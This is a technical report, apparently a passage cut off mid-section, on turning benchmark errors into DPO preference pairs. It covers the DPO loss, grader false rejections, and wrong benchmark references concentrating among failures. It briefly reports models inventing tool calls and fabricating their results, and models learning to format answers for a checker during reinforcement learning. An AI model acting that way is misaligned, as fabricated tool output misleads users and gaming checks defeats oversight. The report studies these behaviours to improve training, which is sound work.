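# Building chosen and rejected answer pairs from benchmark errors for preference fine-tuning

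## How a pair of answers trains a language model

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better and one as worse, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most common method, known as DPO. People or a second model usually judge which answer is better, but the judgment can also come from a benchmark, a set of test questions with known correct answers. When the model gets a question wrong, its answer becomes the worse one in a pair and a correct answer becomes the better one.

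The benchmark in *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) includes questions that models have no tools to answer, such as "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?" The only correct response from a model with no clock or search tool is to say that it lacks them. Instead, a model often invents a function named `get_current_time`, writes out a call to it, and then writes out the time it supposedly returned. A judge model marks that output as a failure. The failure can then be used in a training pair, with the invented call as the rejected answer and an honest reply, such as "I have no tool for that", as the chosen one.

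Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, ReCall-7B, on pairs of this design. To keep it from learning to refuse everything, they added pairs in which the right tool was present, with a chosen answer that called the tool and a rejected answer that declined to help. On questions with no tool available, the rate of invented tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8%. A plain instruction in the prompt had lowered it only to 87.5%. The training also reduced the model's reward on ordinary tool-use tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

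### The probability of a whole answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and on the answer so far. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and the product is the probability of the whole answer. Training code adds logarithms instead of multiplying, as Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, sets out:

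$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *y*ₜ its token at position *t*, and π the model. The sum excludes the prompt's tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give an answer with probability 0.36, whose natural logarithm is about −1.02. Each further token can only lower the answer's probability, so long answers have tiny probabilities. For example, a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003. This makes raw probability a poor way to compare answers of different lengths.

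The simplest use of a correct answer is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of that answer, token by token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes SFT as the stage that teaches format and lays the base for following instructions, and most training recipes put it first. SFT on the honest reply would make that reply more likely, but its loss, the quantity that training minimizes, contains no term for the invented call. The invented call becomes less likely only because all probabilities must sum to one, and the decrease is spread across countless other answers. This matters because, in an example from Rafailov and colleagues, a model should know of a misconception that half of all people hold, yet should not state it in half of its answers. A rejected answer directly specifies which text training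 should make less likely.

### From reward models to DPO

Pairs first entered training by a longer route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People looked at two answers to a prompt and picked one. A separate network, the reward model, then learned to give each answer a score *r* such that differences in score predicted the picks. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry formula:

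$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. In the last step, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty, scaled by a number β, for drifting from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. The penalty matters because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. This method uses several networks and constantly samples new answers, and a badly trained reward model can spoil the result, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

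Rafailov and colleagues removed the reward model by algebra. The penalised objective has an exact solution. The best model takes each answer's probability under the frozen starting model, written π₀ here, multiplies it by exp(*r*/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

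The rescaling factor *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer, far too costly to compute. It depends on the prompt alone, though, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. So *Z* cancels. What remains is a prediction of the pick written purely in terms of the language model, and the language model can therefore train on the pairs directly. With *y*₊ for the chosen answer and *y*₋ for the rejected one, the DPO loss for one pair is

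$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs.

### What one pair does to the model

Each logarithm in the brackets, called a log-ratio, measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. Both log-ratios are zero at the first step. The margin is their difference multiplied by β, and the loss shrinks as the margin grows.

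Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected answer. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was at the start, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47.

How hard the pair still pushes depends on the gradient, the direction and size of the parameter change. With *m* for the margin, Rafailov and colleagues' gradient is

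$$\nabla L = -\beta \,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_- \mid x)\big]$$

Training steps against the gradient, so the bracket raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one. The factor σ(−*m*) is the pair's weight. In the example it is σ(−0.5), about 0.38. Other log-ratios at the same β give these values:

| State of the pair | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
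|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Right order | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Right order by a wide gap | +15 | −15 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wrong order | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Wrong order by a wide gap | −15 | +15 | −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly and almost none to pairs it has already learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. But the weighting can do harm when a faulty benchmark reference puts the correct answer on the rejected side, because the pair then gets the most weight when the model ranks the answers correctly. This is one reason researchers have devised losses that correct for noisy labels.

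"Wrong order" here means wrong relative to the starting point. In Roitman's example, the chosen answer's log-probability rises from −16.1 to −15.3, and the rejected answer's falls from −12.5 to −12.8. At β = 0.1 the margin is +0.11, so the order is already right by DPO's measure and the weight has fallen below 0.5. Yet the model still gives the rejected answer about twelve times the probability of the chosen one. A low DPO loss therefore doesn't prove that the model would now write the correct answer. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

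Training applies the same weight to every token of both answers, so it pushes down the probability of all ten steps in a rejected solution even when only one of them is wrong.

The frozen starting model is the baseline for training. It is normally the model as SFT left it, and its parameters never change, so engineers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Most papers call it the "reference model", which is easy to confuse with a reference answer, the text that a benchmark supplies as correct. The reference model usually got the question wrong, since that is how the pair arose.

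It also limits how far the model drifts from where it began. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO has no separate penalty for this drift. β sets how tight the limit is. At β = 0.1 the weight falls to 0.05 only when the two log-ratios are 30 apart, while at β = 0.5 a gap of 6 is enough. With a larger β, the weight therefore falls sooner and the model stays closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Roitman's table of settings also treats a larger β as more conservative, labelling 0.01 "very aggressive" and 0.5 "very conservative", although a boxed note earlier in the same chapter gets the direction backwards.

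### Correctness pairs and taste pairs

RLHF was developed around questions with no right answer. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and put the results side by side. Choosing the better poem is a matter of preference, so this report calls the two poems a taste pair. Two answers to "Who is the president of the United States?" form a correctness pair, because they can be checked against a reference answer.

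Roitman's example is also a taste pair. The prompt is a request to explain quantum entanglement to a ten-year-old. The chosen answer uses magic coins, and the rejected one is close to a textbook definition. The rejected answer is correct, but it loses because a child wouldn't follow it.

The DPO formula is the same for taste pairs and correctness pairs, but disagreement between raters means different things. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from a DPO model with summaries from an RLHF model, the raters agreed with one another 65% of the time, which is ordinary for judgments of taste. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent this kind of disagreement. If 70% of people pick the first answer, a score lead of about 0.85 reproduces the split, and training on all their votes gives the lowest loss at that lead. In a correctness pair the label should always favor the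 same answer, so the loss keeps falling however wide the score gap grows. Only the pair's shrinking weight in the gradient and the end of training limit the gap. If two careful checkers disagree about a correctness pair, then a checker, the question or the reference is at fault, and someone can find out which.

The grader does not have to be a person. In one experiment from the original DPO work, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening without any human comparisons. For benchmark pairs, a check against a reference answer replaces the classifier.

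### Single answers instead of pairs

Graders pass or fail one output at a time, and a model can be trained on those verdicts without pairing the answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a loss for doing this in *KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It uses the same log-ratio against the frozen starting model as DPO, but subtracts a baseline instead of the rejected answer's log-ratio. The baseline is a rough estimate of how far the model has drifted overall, which the code computes by matching prompts with other prompts' answers. Training pushes good answers above the baseline and bad ones below it. On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, now several generations old, KTO matched or beat DPO on the same data split into single answers. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, a Mistral-7B derivative scored 53.5 after KTO and 40.0 after DPO, and it still scored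 50.0 when KTO used only one answer from each pair. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to improve factual accuracy. The advantage of pairs is that both answers respond to the same prompt, so anything peculiar to that prompt cancels and the training signal comes from the difference between the answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when pairs contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better when they contain a lot. The case for pairing benchmark errors therefore depends heavily on how clean the pairs are.

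### Whose answers, and which questions

An answer is on-policy if the model being trained sampled it. When a pair is built from a benchmark error, the rejected answer starts out on-policy because the model produced it, so training makes an answer the model actually gives less likely. The chosen answer is often not on-policy, because a person or a stronger model wrote it. In Rafailov and colleagues' standard recipe, both answers come from the starting model. When they had only pairs from an unknown model, they first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers to make the model more likely to produce such text.

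Later practice doesn't settle how much on-policy answers matter. Lambert reports that datasets from around the 2024 release of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, pointed to a need for some on-policy answers. In 2025 two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, trained on chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so neither answer was on-policy. Even answers that start on-policy don't stay that way, because standard DPO works from a fixed set of pairs, and after enough updates the stored failures are those of an outdated version of the model.

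Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers may learn from, and a test split, which they hold back for measurement. Rafailov and colleagues kept to this division. For instance, they fine-tuned on the training split of a film-review dataset and scored summaries on the test split of a Reddit dataset. A pair made from a test question puts that question's correct answer into the training data, so a higher score on the question afterwards may reflect only recall. If a benchmark has only test questions, anyone who makes pairs from them needs new questions to measure the result.

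## What counts as an error, and whose error it is

A failing grade shows only that the output did not match the reference answer under the grader's rule. The model may have been wrong, it may have given a correct answer in a form the grader couldn't recognize, or the reference answer may be wrong. Until someone finds out which, the failure is only an apparent error. In all three cases, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer relative to the chosen one.

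### What graders get wrong

A grader can fail a correct output (a false rejection) or pass an incorrect one (a false acceptance). When errors become training pairs, false rejections directly harm the training data because they put correct answers on the rejected side. A false acceptance only leaves out an error that could have made a useful pair.

The simplest grader is exact match, which compares the output with the reference character by character, usually after removing capitals and extra spaces. Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a typical example of a false rejection in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* A model was shown a photo of a jet and asked "What airline is this?" Its answer, "Air France", failed because the reference was "Airfrance". Exact match rarely passes a wrong final answer, since the text has to be identical. Its false acceptances are mostly lucky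 guesses, such as picking the right letter out of four. Looser versions that search for the reference anywhere in the output would also pass "It isn't Airfrance".

Symbolic checkers are less strict because they parse an answer as mathematics and test whether it equals the reference, so 1/2 should match 0.5. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four of them without needing anyone to judge the answers. It paired 4,990 known correct answers with rewrites that had the same meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. The best checker accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst accepted 53.8%. Those two used different software, but two configurations of a single library also disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Hard algebra was rarely the cause. For that library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a period after a correct expression could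 be enough to fail it.

One of the four checkers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites because it could not parse them. A pipeline that records a crash as a failure would count all of these as model errors. The same checker also wrongly accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000, because it tolerated a relative error of one part in 10,000. Xin found that it accepted every off-by-one answer from 10,000 upward and none below.

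On real model outputs, rule-based checkers err mainly by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on mathematical datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers passed were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. They can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90°. The problem is worse outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that a judge model had marked correct. Even multiple-choice questions led to errors when a model wrote out the option's text instead of its letter.

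Unit tests grade code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with expected ones. They tend to err in the other direction, by passing wrong programs, because a program can fail on inputs that nobody thought to test. A sorting function that crashes on an empty list passes if no test contains an empty list. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. In one of them, the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, passed 15.3% of the sampled programs that a longer set of tests failed. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer tests had falsely rejected the rest. Tests written by language models are especially prone to false rejections. In another study in the survey, 61.9% of such tests for software repairs were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

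Checkers that compare computed results can also be too narrow. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of 1,200 cases in which the checker made six false rejections. In all six, the output described the correct surface but divided it into a different mesh of small faces.

A judge model is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the output, and decides whether the answers agree. Judges handle free wording better but tend to accept wrong answers, and some have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey passed 33.6% of incorrect answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems passed no incorrect answers and failed 10.4% of correct ones.

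*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge's false rejection. The task was to find the force between the ends of a chain-like molecule when they are close together. The model gave a general formula and then its value for small separations, −3*E*(0)*x*/(*n*²ℓ²). The reference was 3*E*(0)*x*/(*n*ℓ)². The judge failed the answer, even though the two expressions describe the same force and the minus sign only shows that the ends attract each other.

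Long factual answers often have no single final answer to match. A grader can split the text into claims and check each one against a source. Suppose the answer is a short biography of Marie Curie and the source is a passage about her Nobel Prizes. The claim that she was born in Warsaw is true, but it fails the check if the passage doesn't mention her birthplace. Splitting can also hide a mistake in how claims are connected. "Curie moved to Paris because she had won a Nobel Prize" splits into two true claims, that she moved to Paris and that she won a Nobel Prize, but the prize can't be why she moved, since she won it twelve years later.

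Gupta and Joshi give error rates for a related method, in which a judge checks an answer against a list of criteria. On medical answers, a weak judge marked as met 10.3% of the criteria that a panel of stronger models had judged missed, and marked as missed 6.8% of those the panel had judged met. Checking claims separately also leaves open whether an answer with one false claim in ten should count as a failure.

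### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Most graders check only the final answer, which a model can get right through faulty reasoning, for example when two sign errors cancel out. According to Gupta and Joshi, passing such an output is correct if the grader's goal is a correct final answer, but it is a false acceptance if the goal is valid reasoning.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) gives some idea of how often a correct answer comes with flawed reasoning. The study covers 105 answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, that a verification system had certified. Another model then audited the reasoning without seeing the answer key. In 25 of the 105 cases (24%), it rejected the reasoning although the final answer matched the key. This is weak evidence because no human checked the auditor's verdicts, the auditor saw a shortened version of each chain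 of reasoning, and the 105 answers came from only 47 problems.

An output that passes the grader despite bad reasoning never becomes a rejected answer. If someone later uses it as the chosen answer in a pair, training makes the bad reasoning more likely.

Mostly correct work can also end in a wrong final answer. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about vacuum diagrams, which physicists use to organize certain calculations. In all four attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol found the correct symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, but the model added their reciprocals. The grader was right to count this as an error. Yet almost everything in the failed output is correct, and DPO would lower the probability of all of it along with the mistake.

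### Model, grader and benchmark errors

Ansari and colleagues sort apparent errors by cause into three types. In a model error, the question and reference are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the question and reference are also sound, but the grader marked a correct answer wrong. In a benchmark error, the reference is wrong or the question is defective, for instance because it is ambiguous or leaves out information needed to solve it.

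Each label has a different consequence for a pair that sets the model's output against the reference:

| Label | Model's output | Reference answer | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Wrong | Correct | Sound |
| Grader error | Correct | Correct | Tied: both answers are equally good |
| Benchmark error, wrong reference | Correct | Wrong | Misordered: the better answer is on the rejected side |
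| Benchmark error, wrong reference | Wrong | Wrong | Tied: both answers are equally bad |
| Benchmark error, defective question | Can't be judged | Can't be judged | No valid order |

The benchmark errors take up three rows because the label doesn't show whether the model's answer was correct. Reviewers check the question and the reference first, and stop if either is defective. In one multiple-choice question from the audit, about a model of magnetism, the reference listed statements a and c as true, while GPT-5.6-Sol chose a and b. After experts added the missing assumptions, the correct answer was a, b and c, so both the reference and the model's answer were wrong. Anyone who wants to reverse the pair and reward the model's answer therefore needs to check separately that it is correct.

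The labels are easiest to apply when two formulas are equivalent. In one problem from PHYBench, a benchmark of physics problems up to Olympiad level, three identical balls sit on a smooth surface with a rope tied around them, and a fourth rests on top. Each ball has weight *P*, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6), and the reference was √6*P*/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference, so we can tell the answer is correct without knowing any physics. PHYBench's grader scores a formula by how many edits separate it from the reference, and it gave this answer zero, which is a grader error.

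Missing assumptions are harder. Ansari and colleagues count one as a benchmark error if the solver needs it and can't infer it unambiguously from the question. One problem in CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions, is to find the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins, with the interaction strength set to 1. The problem doesn't specify which of two common spin conventions it uses, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. Neither answer is wrong, so there is no sound way to rank them.

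*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic language models, includes a case that looks similar, but here the reference answer is wrong. A mathematics question translated from English asks how many letters a child writes when she copies out the alphabet five times. The reference answer is 130, based on the 26 letters of English. The question doesn't name the alphabet, but a reader of the Arabic version would reasonably assume the Arabic one, which has 28 letters, and answer 140. If a model gave that answer and it were scored as an error, the resulting pair would have the correct answer as rejected and the wrong one as chosen.

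Some benchmark questions can't be answered as written. One item in PRISM-Physics, a benchmark of advanced physics problems, is a three-option question about an electron's time of flight, but it gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information was insufficient. The reference answer was 33 nanoseconds, so the grader marked the reply wrong. Using the reference as the chosen answer and the reply as the rejected one would train the model to guess rather than say that a question can't be answered. Yin and colleagues wanted the opposite from their pairs about missing tools.

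In other cases two answers are defensible. A question from UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, concerns a particle on a spring with friction. At one critical level of friction, the particle settles as fast as possible without overshooting. The question asks whether less friction could ever bring it back to its resting position sooner. The reference answer is "no" and the model answered "yes". "Yes" is literally correct, because a particle that overshoots can pass through the resting position earlier. The question's writer may have meant "without overshooting", which would make "no" correct, but the reviewer called it a benchmark error because the wording omits that condition.

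Whether an answer counts as an error can depend on how the grader treats such cases. *Theoria* (2026) reports on a system that either certifies an answer or declines to. It certified 105 answers to questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by subject experts. Under strict comparison with the answer key, 96 of them were correct. All 105 were correct if the grader also accepted defensible differences of convention, extraction or interpretation. I would use the generous rule for building pairs, since the strict one would turn the other nine answers into training errors, and a defensible answer is a poor example of what a model shouldn't write.

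Reviewers often disagree about the labels too. In the physics audit, two people independently labeled 196 failures and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of those, one reviewer chose benchmark error and the other chose grader error, so both agreed that the model was not at fault. In only 22 did they disagree about whether the model was at fault.

### The audit of six physics benchmarks

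Ansari and colleagues wanted to know why physicists found the leading models very capable in their own work while the same models scored poorly on physics benchmarks. Faculty and graduate researchers reviewed text-only questions with definite final answers from six benchmarks.

For four of the benchmarks, the audit covered only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. On PHYBench and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), the model had up to five attempts, and a question was included only if every attempt failed. On PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, it had one attempt. Physics PhD students then saw the question, the reference, one of the model's responses and a preliminary AI-written review, and chose a label.

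| Benchmark | Questions tried | Failed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams. Of their 152 failures, the reviewers attributed 148 to the benchmark or the grader and only four to the model. The source of the errors seems to depend heavily on the type of grader. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use rule-based graders, and most of their failures were grader errors. UGPhysics and HLE-Physics use judge models, which made few such mistakes, so most of their remaining failures came from faulty questions and reference answers, which a better grader doesn't fix.

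The model's answer was confirmed correct in the 91 grader errors but was not judged in the 57 benchmark errors, so these figures do not show that the model was right 148 times. The failures came from a very strong model, and a weaker one would have made many more real mistakes. The AI-written preliminary reviews may also have influenced the students. Still, turning these 152 failures directly into pairs would have produced only four known to be sound.

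For the other two benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, experts reviewed every question in their sample, whether or not a model had failed it. They found benchmark errors in 21 of 56 CritPt questions and 30 of 50 CMT-Benchmark questions, so error rates this high are not just a result of selecting questions that models failed.

### Short answers about images

Physics answers are often long formulas, which makes them hard to grade. Ye and colleagues found a similar problem with answers only a few words long. They tested six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on six benchmarks. A judge model then reviewed the answers that the official graders had failed. It was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the image. Human reviewers checked 570 of its verdicts and agreed with 97.6% of those that found an answer acceptable.

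ST-VQA contains questions about text in photographs, such as shop signs. For the four models with downloadable weights, between 28% and 48% of the official errors on it were acceptable answers. On ChartQA-Machine, which contains questions about charts, the share was between 0% and 4%. This is largely because about 86% of ChartQA-Machine's answers are numbers, dates or a yes or no, which leave little room for variation, while a sign can be read out as "STOP", "Stop sign" or "The sign says STOP". Two closed models had shares near 30% even on ChartQA-Machine, but these were based on only 23 and 7 errors.

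Ye and colleagues removed phrases such as "The answer is" from outputs and widened the range of accepted references. These simple repairs recovered only about 17% of the acceptable answers that the official graders had marked wrong. Ye and colleagues warn developers not to treat every answer marked wrong as a real failure when they mine benchmark errors, and the warning applies to building preference pairs.

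### Why failures collect the grader's mistakes

A grader that is right 95% of the time may be accurate enough for measuring a model's score, but it can still produce a very bad set of errors. Every practical grader fails some correct outputs, and a developer who collects errors keeps only the outputs that failed. As a model improves, it produces more correct outputs that the grader might wrongly fail, and fewer incorrect ones, so wrongly failed outputs make up a growing share of the collection.

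Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the rate at which the grader fails correct outputs, and *s* the rate at which it passes incorrect ones. The share of failed outputs that are in fact correct is

$$\frac{a\,r}{a\,r + (1-a)(1-s)}$$

Take a grader with 5% false rejection and 2% false acceptance, and let the model answer 1,000 questions:

| Model's accuracy | Correct outputs failed | Incorrect outputs failed | Share of failures that are correct |
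|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 490 | 5% |
| 70% | 35 | 294 | 11% |
| 90% | 45 | 98 | 31% |
| 98% | 49 | 20 | 71% |

The grader is the same in every row, but its mistakes make up a small share of what the developer collects at 50% accuracy and most of it at 98%.

Real graders can be worse than this one. At the MATH-500 error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey, if a model had 90% accuracy, 48% of the answers failed by the rule-based checker would be correct, as would 69% of those failed by the judge. The judge fails more correct answers than the checker and also passes more wrong ones, a third of them. One study in the survey measured the share directly by auditing 226,000 failed responses and found that 38.5% were correct.

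The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that *r* stays the same as the model improves. A model might learn the format its grader accepts, and during reinforcement learning some models have learned to put answers in the box that a common checker looks for. But Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which could solve complex questions whose answers are harder to match. The ST-VQA results fit this pattern. Among the four open models, the one with the highest official score had the largest share of acceptable "errors" (48%), and the one with the lowest score had the smallest (28%).

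Asking the model several times filters out its occasional mistakes but not the grader's consistent ones. If false rejections were independent and happened 5% of the time, a grader would reject five correct answers in a row about three times in ten million. In practice, a grader that can't recognize a formula will reject it every time. On PHYBench, 40 of the 56 questions marked wrong on all five attempts were grader errors.

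### Why failures collect wrong references

Even a grader that compares answers to references perfectly will mark a correct answer wrong if the reference is wrong. As models improve, questions with correct references drop out of the set of failures, but questions with wrong references tend to stay.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 labels. People have relabeled its 50,000 validation images twice, so it is possible to check which of the original labels are wrong. Guo ran image classifiers on the set and looked at the images they failed. The result follows a simple formula:

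$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set (unrelated to the π that stood for a model earlier), *c* is the share of wrongly labeled images that the classifiers fail, *f* is the share of all images that they fail, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the failures. The formula holds because, out of *N* images, the classifiers fail *fN*, of which π*cN* are wrongly labeled. Whenever *c* is larger than *f*, the failures contain a larger share of wrong labels than the whole set does.

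| Images kept | Share of all images (*f*) | Wrong labels among them (θ) | Wrongly labeled images kept (*c*) | Correctly labeled images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Those one classifier fails | about 25% | 28% | about 63% | about 20% |
| Those all 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% | under 2% |

The last two columns, calculated from the others with the formula, show that requiring all 66 classifiers to fail removes most of the wrongly labeled images too, because at least one classifier usually gives the same wrong label as the key. But it keeps a much smaller share of the correctly labeled images, so the share of wrong labels rises to 61%. Only 11% of the remaining images are the hard cases a developer would want, with a correct label and a single labeled object that every classifier fails to name.

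### The ImageNet-A exception

Selecting examples by model failure may not always concentrate wrong labels. ImageNet-A is a set of difficult photographs that its builders also selected by classifier failure. Guo had one annotator relabel 200 of its images without seeing any model's output. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide, 10% had a wrong label, about the same share as in ordinary ImageNet. Because the other 60 were undecided, the true share among all 200 could be anywhere from 7% (if none of the 60 were mislabeled) to 37% (if all were).

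Part of the explanation is that human annotators had already cleaned the set, keeping only clear pictures of single objects after the classifiers had failed on them. The selection rule was also unusual, since it let the classifier choose among only 200 labels. When Guo applied a version of this rule to ordinary ImageNet images, it kept only 2.3% of them. A curve fitted to the other selection rules predicted that 60.4% of the kept images would have wrong labels, but only 24.1% did. When the classifier could choose among all 1,000 labels, the rule kept 6.9% of the images, and the prediction was within four percentage points of the actual rate.

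This is likely because a short list of labels makes guessing easier. If the object's true name isn't on the list, a classifier may choose the same wrong label as the answer key, and the image then counts as a success. Still, 24.1% is nearly four times the 6.5% of wrong labels among the images Guo started with. The restricted rule reduced the concentration of wrong labels, and human review removed what remained.

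### What carries over to text

The formula carries over because it only involves counting. The mechanism also carries over, provided that models fail questions with wrong references more often than other questions. UGPhysics illustrates the mechanism with text questions. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 22 of 100 questions, and 18 of those had benchmark errors. If all 78 questions it passed were sound, then 18% of the full set was faulty, compared with 82% of the questions it failed. Nobody reviewed the 78, so the real difference may be smaller.

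The ImageNet percentages do not apply to other datasets. Guo's curve was inaccurate even on other image collections. On a newer version of ImageNet, it predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed had wrong labels, but human relabeling found 67%. With text, grading is an additional source of error. An image classifier picks from a fixed list, so its answer either matches the reference label or doesn't, but a language model can express one answer in many ways, so its recorded failures include the grader's mistakes as well as the benchmark's.

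The closest evidence in Guo's study comes from VQA v2, where people and models answer questions about images in words. Ten annotators answered each question, and Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of them had given it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of the whole sample, a median of 44% of the questions each model failed, and 66% of the questions all six models failed. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, but it is a poor basis for marking a model's answer wrong. AdVQA, another set of questions chosen because models failed them, had a lower share of disputed answers than VQA v2, at 10.5%. Its builders had removed questions that annotators judged invalid, so here too human review seems to have counteracted the effect of selecting questions that models fail. Guo's companion study of text benchmarks is still in preparation.

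### Using failures to find faulty questions

The same concentration makes failures a good place to look for faults. *Jais 3* used failures to clean 15 sets of Arabic benchmark questions, sending every question that at least one strong model had failed to three judge models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure alone did not count as proof of a fault. *Jais 3* removed a question only if all three judges found a problem serious enough to prevent reliable scoring.

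This removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. MedAraBench, a medical benchmark, lost the largest share, 18.2%. The judges traced about half of the problems to the reference answer. Some references were out of date. One gave the number of NATO members as 15, although the alliance now has 32. Others excluded reasonable alternatives, as in a question about Arab culture that had three equally plausible options but accepted only one.

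Stronger models gained more from the cleaning. On MedAraBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose by 14.3 points, while that of Hala-1.2B, a small model, rose by 1.1. We would expect this if faulty questions make up a larger share of a strong model's failures. But the selection exaggerates the effect, because a question could only be removed if a strong model had failed it. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also one of the judges.

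The procedure can't detect a faulty question if every strong model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Those models produce no rejected answers for the question, but a weaker model that answers it correctly will be marked wrong, and its correct answer can become the rejected answer in a pair.

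## Deciding disputed cases

Some failures are easy to label. A call to a tool that doesn't exist is a model error, and a correct formula marked wrong because of its unfamiliar form is a grader error. The rest are disputed cases, where the model's answer conflicts with the reference and nobody yet knows which is right. Adjudication, the further review that settles these cases, determines whether the pair goes into training unchanged, goes in with changes, or stays out.

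### Three kinds of dispute

In the simplest disputed cases, the model is right and the reference is wrong. *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention* (Rahman, Pechmann and Harris, 2026) uses messages from online support groups for people quitting smoking. Annotators sorted them into 25 intents under a guideline that ranked some intents above others. A message that opened with "good morning" and went on to encourage another member belonged under "support". If an annotator labelled it "greetings", a model that correctly answered "support" was marked wrong.

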